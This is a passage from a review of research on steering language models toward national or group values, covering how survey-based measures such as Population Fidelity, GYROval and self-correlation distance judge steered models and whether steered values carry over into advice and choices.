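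To test whether recognition causes the consistency, Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which trait or value an item was meant to test. For personality, the share fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models. For Schwartz's values, it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent. It fell in five of the eight models, and chance could explain the drop ($p = 0.078$). The evidence that recognition causes the consistency is therefore strong for personality but only suggestive for values.

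Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models, it raised the share for values from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items, but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. This fits the idea that instruction tuning trains models to give the expected answer when that answer is recognisable.

People recognise what a question about God is about, so it isn't a fault in itself for a model to do the same. But a model told to answer as a Jordanian can use the same cues to work out which answer a Jordanian is supposed to give, which is a problem for value-steering. Song and colleagues found that demographic personas changed questionnaire answers much as real groups differ, but didn't change the probabilities of everyday replies in that way. Consistent answers on a familiar questionnaire are therefore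 not enough to show that the persona has a stable outlook.

### Closed and open formats

If fixed options distort a model's answers, free text might give a better picture of its values. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared the two formats in steered models. Five models answered the ten map items as a married 52-year-old man with higher education from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They chose from the options in their usual order or in reverse, responded to a statement with a clear stance, or responded freely. GPT-4o converted the free text into survey answers, and its conversions matched the researchers' own reading in 96 per cent of 200 checked cases.

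Reversing the order of the answer options was enough to change some scores substantially. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o's match with Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62, while Mistral Large 2's rose from 57 to 76. GPT-4's match with the United States fell from 74 to 49. One item can change the score by at most 10 points, so each of these shifts involved more than one answer. A developer who tested only one order could have reported a good match or a poor one, depending on the order used.

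Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. In English, one of the two open formats gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, including all five for the United States but only two of the five for Bangladesh. The paper's Bengali results add little, because most of them repeat the English figures shifted by one column, which looks like a mistake in the table.

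The open formats also replaced the question of how justifiable abortion is with a request for an opinion on the statement that it is always justifiable. The Hofstede version used a claim about "the Germans", which tests knowledge of Germans more than the ability to answer as one. Free text may well be closer to ordinary use, but a higher score in that format doesn't show that it reveals the model's true values.

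Free text lets a model give an answer that the survey left out. In the open formats, the models sometimes gave no classifiable opinion on God or abortion when answering as a German or an American. Kabir and colleagues interpret this as a sign of societies that leave such matters to the individual, though it could also come from safety training. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues retested the choices between lives in different countries with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

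### Stable ranks and shifting scores

The best reply to these results is that a measure can be useful even if its absolute scores move. Bathroom scales that add two kilograms to everyone still show who is heavier. *GYROval* applies this reasoning to twenty models. Each of its scenarios offers two acceptable courses of action, and a model's score on an axis is the share of its choices at the secular or emancipative end. The emancipative end stands for autonomy, choice, equality and voice, as opposed to obedience.

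The scenarios cover seven topics and put the model in four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging another's behaviour. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. The table shows the average correlation between the models' rankings when one of these conditions changes. A correlation of 1 means the order stays the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

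| What changes | Obedient–emancipative axis | Sacred–secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.966 | 0.989 |
| Language | 0.901 | 0.791 |
| Role | 0.653 | 0.347 |
| Topic | 0.592 | 0.413 |

All of these figures are above chance. Those for role and topic are lower partly because each role and topic has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not reach 1. For role on the sacred–secular axis, the estimated maximum is 0.559. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle moved by nine places or more. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. The ranking therefore reliably separates the extremes, but a difference of a few places in the middle means little.

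The scores varied widely with the model's role and the topic, despite the high correlations for language and temperature. Averaged over all models, 57 per cent of choices were secular and emancipative when the model acted as an agent, and 80 per cent were when it judged someone else's behaviour. The share varied almost as much across topics, from 55 per cent for science to 76 per cent for family.

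*GYROval* answers only part of the case against stability. It used a single prompt template, so it didn't test the changes of tone that moved Mistral-7B on the map. It also kept the answer options in a fixed order. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that simply preferred the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in every role and both languages, and its rank would be very stable. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they didn't keep the details. Meyer and colleagues found that such biases are stable within a model, so stable ranks alone can't rule them out.

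The researchers also added a direction derived from the models' own choices to the activations of four open models. This reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of answers, which they take as support for a real value inside the model. But because the emancipative and secular options usually came second, the direction could partly represent a preference for the second option. They did not run the comparison on control scenarios that might have shown whether the direction was specific to values.

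Even if the ranks reflect real values, they support comparisons between models and not a match with a country. Suppose that 65 per cent of a country's people would choose the emancipative option in these scenarios, and that three models chose it at the following rates:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an adviser | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| As an agent | 40% | 55% | 70% |

The models rank in the same order in both roles, but Model B matches the country exactly as an adviser, while Model C is closest as an agent. The ranking can't show which model matches the country, because that depends on how emancipative each model is, not only on their order. Researchers would also need people's answers to the same scenarios, and *GYROval* has none. *GYROval* does not place the models on the map of countries, because a share of choices and a map coordinate are in different units.

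The same limit applies to comparing one model before and after steering. If the steered version scores as more secular under every role and wording, a developer can fairly say that steering made it more secular. But a claim that it is now as secular as the Swedes depends on its actual score, which can move by more than a fifth of the scale when only the role changes.

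## Does matching the average mean matching the population?

A steered model could match Sweden's average answers under every role and wording and still misrepresent Swedes. A national average is correct whenever the errors for different groups cancel out, and it doesn't show which opinions go together or how much people disagree. Researchers have begun to test accuracy for each group, links between opinions, and the amount of disagreement separately, and steered models mostly do much worse on these tests than on averages.

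### A score for differences between groups

Da Silva and colleagues call their test Population Fidelity. They divide a survey sample into groups whose members share a country, survey wave, sex, age band, education, employment and marital status. For each group $i$, they compare the survey's distribution of answers, $s_i$, with the distribution $m_i$ that the model gives when prompted with that group's profile. The test has three parts, all using the earth mover's distance $D$.

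Accuracy is the average closeness to each group's real answers:

$$S_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(s_i, m_i)$$

Adaptability measures whether the model's groups differ from one another as much as the survey's groups do. The researchers take the median distance across all pairs of groups, then divide the model's median by the survey's to get a ratio $A$. The score is the smaller of $A$ and $1/A$, so halving the differences lowers it as much as doubling them.

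Structure measures whether the differences fall between the right groups. It is the rank correlation between the model's pairwise distances and the survey's. It equals 1 if both put the pairs in the same order from most to least alike, and negative correlations count as zero.

The fidelity score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{PFS} = (S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}$$

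Centre alignment stays outside the score, so that a good average cannot make up for missing differences.

Suppose that 20 per cent of group A, 30 per cent of group B and 70 per cent of group C answer yes to a question. If the groups are equally large, 40 per cent of the population says yes. All three models below match that figure exactly.

| Model | Yes answers in A / B / C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Fidelity |
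|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 / 40 / 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating | 0 / 20 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Shuffled | 30 / 70 / 20 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a yes-or-no question, the distance between two groups is the gap between their yes shares. In the survey, A and B are 10 points apart, B and C 40, and A and C 50. The exaggerating model doubles every gap, to 20, 80 and 100, which halves its adaptability but keeps the pairs in the same order. The shuffled model has gaps of 40, 50 and 10. Their median is 40, as in the survey, so its adaptability is perfect. But it makes A and C the most similar pair when they are the least similar in the survey, and the rank correlation between its gaps and the survey's is −0.5.

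The flat and exaggerating models are equally accurate, because both miss the groups by 20, 10 and 30 points. But someone who wanted to know which group to approach about the policy would learn nothing from the flat model and a lot from the exaggerating one. The geometric mean also matters, because with an ordinary average of the three parts, the shuffled model would score 0.56 despite attributing group C's opinions to group B.

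The structure score also has a flaw, because it measures the gaps between groups but ignores which group is higher. A model that answered 60/50/10 would reverse the order of the groups, making the keenest supporters the strongest opponents. Yet its gaps are 10, 40 and 50 points, as in the survey, so its structure and adaptability scores are both perfect. With an accuracy of 0.60, its fidelity is 0.84, higher than the exaggerating model's. Checking whether the groups' averages are in the right order would catch this. But the flaw can only make a model look better than it is, so it cannot explain low scores.

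### Machine bias

Population Fidelity extends an earlier study of the same survey data. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that on each topic a model gave strongly biased answers that varied little from one social group to another, and that the direction of the bias changed at random between topics. This pattern, which they named machine bias, differs from the common worry they were examining, that models favour the views of particular groups.

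When Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, answered for the groups, the median distance between them on happiness was 0.033, compared with 0.115 in the survey. The model's error for each group depended mostly on how far the group's real answers were from the model's average answer. In the most extreme cases, that distance explained 93 to 95 per cent of the variation in error.

The flat model in the table shows how this can be mistaken for social bias. It answers 40 per cent for every group, so it misses group B by 10 points and group C by 30. A researcher who looked at this question alone might conclude that the model favours group B, but on the next question its single answer might be closest to group C.

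Da Silva and colleagues reproduced these findings and asked whether more variation between groups would solve the problem. The groups differed too little in 43 of 52 tests of models without cultural fine-tuning. They differed too much in the other nine, which all concerned religious attendance or trust. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the models were mostly distinguishing between the wrong groups.

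### High accuracy without structure

The full results cover 164 combinations of a model version, a question and a way of reading the answer. Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the weakest of the three parts in 159 of them, and accuracy was never the weakest.

The researchers compared the model's accuracy of 0.83 with that of a baseline that ignores demographics. The baseline gives every group the same answers, the survey's centre, so it is a flat model built from real data. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it equalled or beat the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. In 52 combinations, the model's average error was more than twice the baseline's.

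This comparison is somewhat unfair because the baseline uses the survey's true centre, which the models weren't given. In the example, a model that answered 45/55/95 would get every difference between groups right. Its accuracy would still be only 0.75, below the flat model's 0.80, because it puts each group 25 points too high. A model that scores below the baseline may therefore still have learned something about the groups. The structure scores are better evidence of whether it has, because a uniform shift on a yes-or-no question doesn't change them.

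Centre alignment was a weak guide to fidelity. When the researchers repeated the analysis within single demographic categories, such as students or Australians, the average correlation between centre alignment and fidelity ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, depending on the question and method. A developer who picks the model with the best centre alignment will on average get slightly better fidelity, but could easily pick a model with no fidelity at all.

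### How much of this is noise?

A low structure score could also come from noise in the survey. If the human groups are small, their answers contain a lot of sampling noise, and even a perfect model would fail to reproduce the measured differences between groups. The usual check is a human ceiling, the score that one random half of the respondents gets against the other half. Neither the paper nor its appendices give one for structure.

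The groups are small enough for sampling error to matter. The 26,981 respondents fall into 687 groups of about 39 people each, and some groups have only 20. If half the members of a group trust other people, a sample of 20 will typically miss the true share by about 11 percentage points. Two groups with identical views can therefore look quite different in the data, and a model that correctly gave them identical answers would lose points.

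A rough calculation for the trust question suggests how far sampling noise could lower the score. The groups' trust shares lie about 13 points from the centre on average. If every group had only 20 respondents and the shares followed a normal distribution, a little under half of the variation between groups would be chance, and a model that knew every group's true share would get a structure score of about 0.5. With 39 respondents per group, it would get about 0.7. If the model's own answers were also samples of 20, the score would fall to about 0.3. Noise probably lowers the scores considerably, but these ceilings are all far above 0.06.

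Some of the models' results also support this. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only recent proprietary model in the study, had a fidelity score of 0.726 on religious attendance. When the researchers sampled written answers to that question, no model's accuracy exceeded 0.833, so a fidelity score that high requires a structure score of at least 0.46.

Terra's result is also the study's best evidence for the view that models represent populations. GPT-3's archived answers to the same question had a fidelity of zero. Across 120 comparisons within demographic categories, Terra had better structure than GPT-3 in 109 but better centre alignment in only 54. So its advantage was mainly in the differences between groups, where surface agreement would predict no improvement. Terra scored lower on the other questions, with 0.373 on happiness, 0.416 on trust and 0.270 on political ideology, where GPT-3 scored higher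 at 0.317. Four questions and one proprietary model are not enough to show whether the religious attendance result is an exception or an early sign of a trend.

Another test of a large proprietary model found errors like those of the exaggerating model. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had two models, one of them Claude, vote as individual Americans in several elections. Claude's error for the whole electorate never exceeded 3.1 percentage points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. In every election, both models underestimated the Democratic vote among men and among voters with at most a high-school education. They exaggerated the differences between gender groups and between education groups, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total. The errors for racial groups were less regular. The largest, 13.5 points or slightly more in both models, was for Native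 American voters in 2020, but that group had only 89 people.

### Fine-tuning moves the centre

Da Silva and colleagues used the same measures to re-test CultureLLM-style training. For each of six open models, they compared a German and a Mexican version with the original on four questions, using both ways of reading answers, which gives 48 comparisons per country.

The Mexican versions' gain of 0.038 at the Mexican centre is hardly in doubt, because it barely changed when the researchers sampled the answers again. The fall of 0.010 in their fidelity within Mexico is much less certain, because it shrinks to 0.001 under a variant of the score that keeps negative correlations instead of setting them to zero. The safest conclusion is that Mexican training made the average more Mexican without improving how well the versions reproduce the differences among Mexicans.

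Training did reduce the amount of variation. Median adaptability fell from 0.616 to 0.421 within Mexico and, after German training, from 0.754 to 0.496 within Germany. Structure started low and hardly changed. The training method offers a simple explanation for the reduced variation, since learning one answer for all Mexicans would push a model to represent them as more alike.

The models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. German training raised the fidelity of Gemma-4-31B's answers about happiness within Germany by 0.371 but barely moved the centre. Muse-Glimmer-30B improved on average across all questions under both kinds of training, but no model improved on all four questions under both ways of reading answers.

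Training on the full distribution of answers might avoid the loss of variation. The researchers tried this on one model with 2 billion parameters, using Cao and colleagues' data for 46 countries. Median centre alignment rose from 0.842 to 0.883 and median fidelity from 0.259 to 0.330, though fidelity fell in as many of the eight tests as it rose. On trust, this version and the Mexican one had almost the same centre alignment (0.814 and 0.815), but fidelity was 0.425 for this version and 0 for the Mexican one. The version trained on full distributions had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included the trust and happiness questions for four of the five countries tested.

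A further version learned the answer shares of 22 American subgroups. Its fidelity fell in six of the eight tests, but the test groups came from Australia, Germany, Mexico and Russia as well as the United States, so this shows only that what the model learned about American subgroups did not transfer. The study did not test a model trained on one country's subgroups on new questions in the same country, which would be a fairer trial of the method.

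### Which opinions go together

Structure also includes the links between opinions. Williams and colleagues compared steering methods on marginal distributions and these links, using 193 WVS questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. For persona prompting, they told Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to answer as a member of each group. For fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 Mini versions trained on Reddit forums, such as one where Germans answer questions about Germany.

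Fine-tuning brought the model's marginal distributions closer to the survey's for all ten groups and did better than persona prompting for eight of them. The researchers then calculated, for each pair of questions, how strongly the ten group averages rose and fell together. They did this for the survey and for each steering method, and correlated each method's results with the survey's.

| | Match between questions | Match between 12 broad topics |
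|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human data with the links destroyed | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompting reproduces the pattern of correlations better than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning matches the marginal distributions better. A developer who compared only marginal distributions would therefore have picked the method with the worse pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate version for each group lets the versions drift apart, whereas one model with ten prompts keeps a common basis. But persona prompting's lead is small compared with the distance to the human ceiling, and fine-tuning had a slightly smaller typical error in the size of each correlation (0.638 against 0.679).

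These numbers come from one small model and are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Excluding the 18 questions without ordered answers leaves 15,225 pairs of questions, but each correlation uses only ten points, one per group. People in Germany and the Middle East probably differ far more on religion or gender roles than men and women do across the whole survey. A few regional groups may therefore determine most of the correlations, and a model that misplaced one of them could lose much of its score. The ceiling of 0.999 shows that the human averages are precise, but it doesn't show that the same pattern would appear with ten other groups.

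The test also can't detect a model that gets every group's shares right but combines opinions wrongly within each person, as Kumagae and Kaneko's shuffling proof showed. Population Fidelity can't either, because it too uses only each group's shares. Both tests can show whether the remaining errors in a model's answers distort the relations between groups, and in these studies those errors usually do.

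### One person's answers

Testing how opinions combine within a person requires complete questionnaires. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 143 WVS questions in a single conversation, repeated the conversation many times, and treated each one as a respondent. For every pair of questions $i$ and $j$, the correlation across respondents forms one entry in a table $C$. The self-correlation distance compares the model's table with a country's:

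$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(C^{\text{model}}_{ij} - C^{\text{human}}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

The published values are too small to be this raw sum over 143 questions. Libovický presumably rescaled them, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. The distances between human populations range from 0.64 for China and Iran to 0.95 for the United States and Iran.

When it generated reasoning before each answer, Mistral-7B came closer to American averages than any other model did. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, within the range for pairs of Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, well above that between Americans and Iranians. Its answers were also too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people. Llama 3 was further from the American averages (0.059) but closer in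 self-correlation distance (1.29). Across all the models, countries and languages tested, a better match on averages tended to go with a worse match on correlations ($r = -0.389$).

Mistral's rigid answers suggest a respondent who fits a type too well, such as someone who is conservative on every subject even though most real conservatives make exceptions. But the model may just be staying consistent with its earlier answers, since one conversation contains all 143 questions. Some of the correlation may also be due to chance. Libovický recommends dozens of repetitions, but with 50 conversations, two unrelated questions will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.14, compared with 0.03 in a human sample of 1,200. Comparing the model with equally small samples of people would remove that difference.

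None of the four models was told to answer as an American or as anyone else. Random variation between conversations with the same unsteered model is a poor substitute for differences between people, and there is no particular reason it should follow human patterns. The results show that a model's averages can be close to a population's even when the correlations between its answers are unrealistic. They don't show how a model would do if each conversation began with a different person's profile.

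### Loss of variety

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, started from choices between pairs of policy proposals by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. For each person, they gave open models of up to 32 billion parameters the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then had the models choose between the proposals in the same 20 pairs.

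To compare variety, the researchers fitted a two-dimensional map to the human choices and another to each model's. Each map placed people and proposals so that their positions predicted the choices. The researchers then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to align its proposals as closely as possible with the human ones, and compared how widely the simulated and real people were scattered. In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the human variance. At 10.5 per cent, the simulated people are spread about a third as widely as the real ones.

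The models were also poor at predicting individuals. On held-out choices in Chile, they picked the same proposal as the real person 53 to 61 per cent of the time. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal, based on earlier human choices, was right 68 per cent of the time.

The original prompts gave a person's political position as a number without saying which end of the scale was left. When the researchers labelled the ends for Qwen3-32B, the proposals that divided left from right in its answers matched the human ones much more closely. The correlation with the human pattern rose from −0.44 to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. But in Chile, the variance among simulated people fell from 6.2 to 1.6 per cent of the human figure. A developer who checked only the left–right divisions would have counted the change as a clear success and missed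 the loss of variety.

Some of the lost variety follows from the design. Let $Y$ be an opinion and $X$ everything the prompt mentions about a person. The variance of the opinion then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term of the sum is the variation between people with different profiles, and the second is the disagreement among people with the same profile. A model that gives the typical answer for each profile reproduces only the first. That variation may be small here, since adding personal characteristics to a statistical predictor based on the proposals' popularity raised its accuracy only from 67.9 to 68.7 per cent. Even a model that always gave the typical answer for each age, sex and political position would probably have produced a population with much less varied answers than the real one.

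Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that short profiles can restrict variety, but they did not estimate by how much. Their results are good evidence that simulated populations built from short profiles, a common method, are too uniform, but weaker evidence that the models lack information about human disagreement. The researchers tried three temperatures in Chile, and letting the models choose more randomly did not solve this uniformity.

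More variety in a model's answers is not always an improvement. In the study by Williams and colleagues, persona prompting made answers too uniform, often reducing them to a single option. But OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than the survey's, overstating how much Germans disagree.

### When the links between values look human

In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, steering a model along one axis of the cultural map also shifted its position on the other. This apparent defect is the strongest sign of learned structure in steered models. Dang and colleagues call it entanglement and compare it with the link between the axes among real countries, where secular societies tend to put more weight on self-expression. On this reading, the model has learned that secular values and self-expression go together, and steering reveals the connection.

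The steering vectors contain no country's survey results, so the link between secular and self-expressive values must come from the model's own training or from the dilemmas behind the vectors. The link also runs in the same direction as among countries. The two vectors move the models along largely overlapping paths on the map, so models become more self-expressive as they become more secular.

However, the two links differ in size more than they seem to. The models' spillover of 72 to 81 per cent is a ratio of two movements, while the figure for countries, 0.474, is a correlation. If countries are equally spread along both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit more secular than another is on average 0.474 units more self-expressive. The models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units for each unit, around one and a half times as much, so their spillover would overstate a real connection.

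The size of the spillover also depended on the setting and the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 52 per cent in dilemmas about law and 81 per cent in dilemmas about work. Adding a country profile to the prompt reduced Llama's overall figure from 72 to 53 per cent, close to the level expected from the human correlation. It reduced Gemma's only from 77 to 73 per cent.

A simpler explanation is that both vectors partly capture a general contrast between progressive and conservative options. That would be a real pattern in opinion, but a crude one that some countries don't fit. Russia, for example, is fairly secular but puts little weight on self-expression. A model whose secular and self-expression scores always rise and fall together cannot match such a country without a separate correction. Representing a population also depends on how values correlate among its people, which may differ from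 how they correlate across countries.

Dang and colleagues tested only two axes, on small models. A stronger test would steer models along several pairs of values, some closely linked in human data and others unrelated. If the spillover were large for the linked pairs and near zero for the unrelated ones, the models would have learned how human values are connected. If it were about the same for every pair, the resemblance to the human correlation would be a coincidence.

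## Do steered values carry over into what the model does?

A model could give a population's survey answers, with the right links between them, and still treat its users as it did before. Users ask for advice, such as whether to lend money to a friend, rather than for a rating of how important security is. The model's responses to such requests are a better test of the competing positions than another questionnaire. If steering gave the model something of a population's outlook, its advice, judgments and choices should shift too, even without training on them. They should stay roughly the same if steering produced only surface agreement. The result also matters to people who ask for consent and accountability, because a model affects a population mainly through what it does.

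Researchers have rarely observed steered models in real use. They mostly rely on stand-ins for behaviour, such as verdicts on other people's conflicts, moves in text games and comments on proposed laws.

### Lowering one value at a time

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They compiled 594 short statements, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values, and combined them with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 survey-style questions. Each question asked the model to rate a statement from 1 to 6, for instance on how much it motivates the model's actions. They first recorded each model's usual rating of every statement. To lower Security, they then changed the rating of every Security statement to 1, kept the usual ratings for the other nine values, and trained the model on the resulting ratings.

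They did this for each value in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, producing thirty altered versions. A control version of each model went through the same training with no ratings changed, so any difference between an altered version and its control should come from the changed ratings, not the training format.

On statements held out of training, the rating of the target value fell by 2.26 points for Falcon3, 2.39 for Llama 3.1 and 2.57 for Qwen3. The other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average. When hedonism was the target, however, its rating fell by less than 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and not at all for Falcon3.

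Nie and colleagues then turned to a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a person who has only just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdict that someone who held that value strongly would give. In this example the value is Security, which favours "not at fault" if held strongly and "at fault" if held weakly. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable, rating the values 4.1 out of 5 on average and the verdicts 4.4.

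The researchers did not expect a single value to overturn many verdicts, so they measured changes in the probability of each one. Let $\Delta_{\text{low}}$ be the change in the probability of the verdict that fits weak commitment, $\Delta_{\text{high}}$ the change for the verdict that fits strong commitment, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the change for the remaining verdict, all measured against the control. The probability gain is

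$$PG = \Delta_{\text{low}} - \Delta_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the control gives the loan post a 60 per cent chance of "not at fault", 30 per cent of "at fault" and 10 per cent of "neutral", and the version with lowered Security gives 50, 40 and 10. The probability of "at fault" rises by 10 points and that of "not at fault" falls by 10, which add up to a gain of 20 per cent. The most likely verdict is still "not at fault". The gain can reach 200 per cent, so it is not the share of verdicts that changed.

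| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| **Average, weighted by number of posts** | **5.1** | **10.6** | **18.5** |

Of the seven values with enough posts, five shifted in the expected direction in all three models, and none of those shifts is likely to be due to chance. This is evidence against the strongest form of the surface-agreement view, because the models were trained only on ratings of general statements, yet their judgments of detailed conflicts changed in a related way.

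The averages make the effect look larger and more orderly than it is. A gain of 18.5 per cent means that about 9 percentage points of probability moved from one verdict to its opposite, and a gain of 5.1 per cent means that fewer than 3 points did. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen3's total. Without it, Qwen3's average would be 9.5 per cent, slightly below Llama's 10.2.

The main results also report each version's score only on posts about its own target value. If most Security posts resemble the loan example, a model could improve its score by judging every poster more harshly. Running the version with lowered Security on posts about other values would show whether this happened, much as putting the wrong country in the prompt tests a gain in survey scores.

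### Where the transfer fails

Training lowered survey ratings of held-out Conformity statements by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but every model's verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was the cause. About three-quarters of the Conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only a fifth contained words of action such as "choose" or "support". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements as things a person actively does, keeping the value the same, and retrained the models. The verdicts then moved in the right direction, with gains of 3.6 for Falcon3, 2.8 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen3.

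The reverse change weakened values that had transferred well. When GPT-4o rewrote the Universalism statements in terms of restraint or keeping things as they are, Qwen3's gain dropped from 14.6 to −11.8. The rewriting may have changed their meaning somewhat, but the same pattern appeared for Self-direction and Benevolence in all three models. Wording could matter a great deal for cultural fine-tuning, since many World Values Survey questions are about how important or justifiable something is, not what the respondent would do.

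Raising a value worked less well than lowering it. When the researchers set the target ratings to 6, the average shift in the intended direction was 0.6 per cent for Falcon3, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen3. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to go up. Steering towards a real population usually requires raising some values and lowering others, for instance putting more weight on tradition and less on self-direction.

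Other steering methods did even worse. Activation steering produced average gains between −0.8 and 1.2 per cent, even though the researchers had picked the layer where it changed survey ratings most. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one statement over its opposite, produced average gains between −3.6 and 1.1 per cent.

Activation steering can still change choices in some cases. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) adjusted features inside the model, which made simulated people gradually more or less willing to take risks in a lottery and had similar effects in a game about dividing money. Prompts gave less precise control. Describing an agent as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble even for very low rewards. The results may differ from those of Nie and colleagues because they derived their steering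 directions from value statements, whereas this paper's directions targeted the behaviour being tested.

Nie and colleagues also ran some of the altered models through MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that tracks a player's points and the harm the player does. Lowering Achievement reduced the game score in all three models, by 3.1 to 9.6 points, and reduced the harm slightly. But the prompt told the models to complete achievements and maximise points, so the task closely matched the trained value. Lowering Power raised Qwen3's game score by 6.6 points but reduced the other two models' scores. The game's measure of power-seeking rose in Llama, fell in Falcon3 and stayed the same in Qwen3.

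None of these experiments tried to match a population. A model that gives every Security statement the lowest rating does not resemble the population of any country. The experiments show that training on survey answers can change a model's judgments outside the survey, but they do not show that training on Jordanian answers would make a model judge the loan dispute as Jordanians do.

### Values that fit together across questionnaires

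Prompts can also produce behaviour that fits a value. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven open models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and explained in one sentence what that meant. They ran each of ten such prompts 100 times and combined the replies into a simulated population. They then correlated each value with each of a range of behaviours, such as donating to a certain cause, and compared the correlations with those from human studies.

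The two sets of correlations agreed fairly well. Averaged over five tests of behaviour, the agreement ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3-8B to 0.68 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 is a perfect match. The models did more than repeat the prompt, since a sentence about power contains nothing about which charities a person supports.

However, most of the "behaviour" consisted of answers to further questionnaires about personality, helpfulness and everyday habits. The study therefore shows that a value prompt leads to coherent self-descriptions. The closest thing to a choice was a game in which players weighed their own gain against contributing to others, where agreement was highest, at 0.78 on average. Real people also rarely resemble these prompts. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53 per cent of people had no single dominant value, and their simulation came closest to the human value structure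 when they used a model with no value prompt to represent this group.

### Stated values and actions without steering

Scoring a steered model on a survey makes sense only if a model's survey answers are related to how it acts. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* with 206 World Values Survey questions. GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios for the questions, each with two opposed actions. In one scenario about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each end of the survey scale, and separately asked it to rate each action.

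The correlation between survey answers and ratings of actions was only 0.1 to 0.3 in most cases. Smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly showed no significant correlation or a negative one, while two of the Qwen2.5 models reached about 0.4 with one method. These are older open models, and rating an action is still stating a preference. Unprompted choices could correlate even less with the survey answers.

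In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) studied models' actual replies as well as their questionnaire answers. Questionnaires made for people might fail on language models just because they ask about the wrong traits, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers fell into five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies on the same traits.

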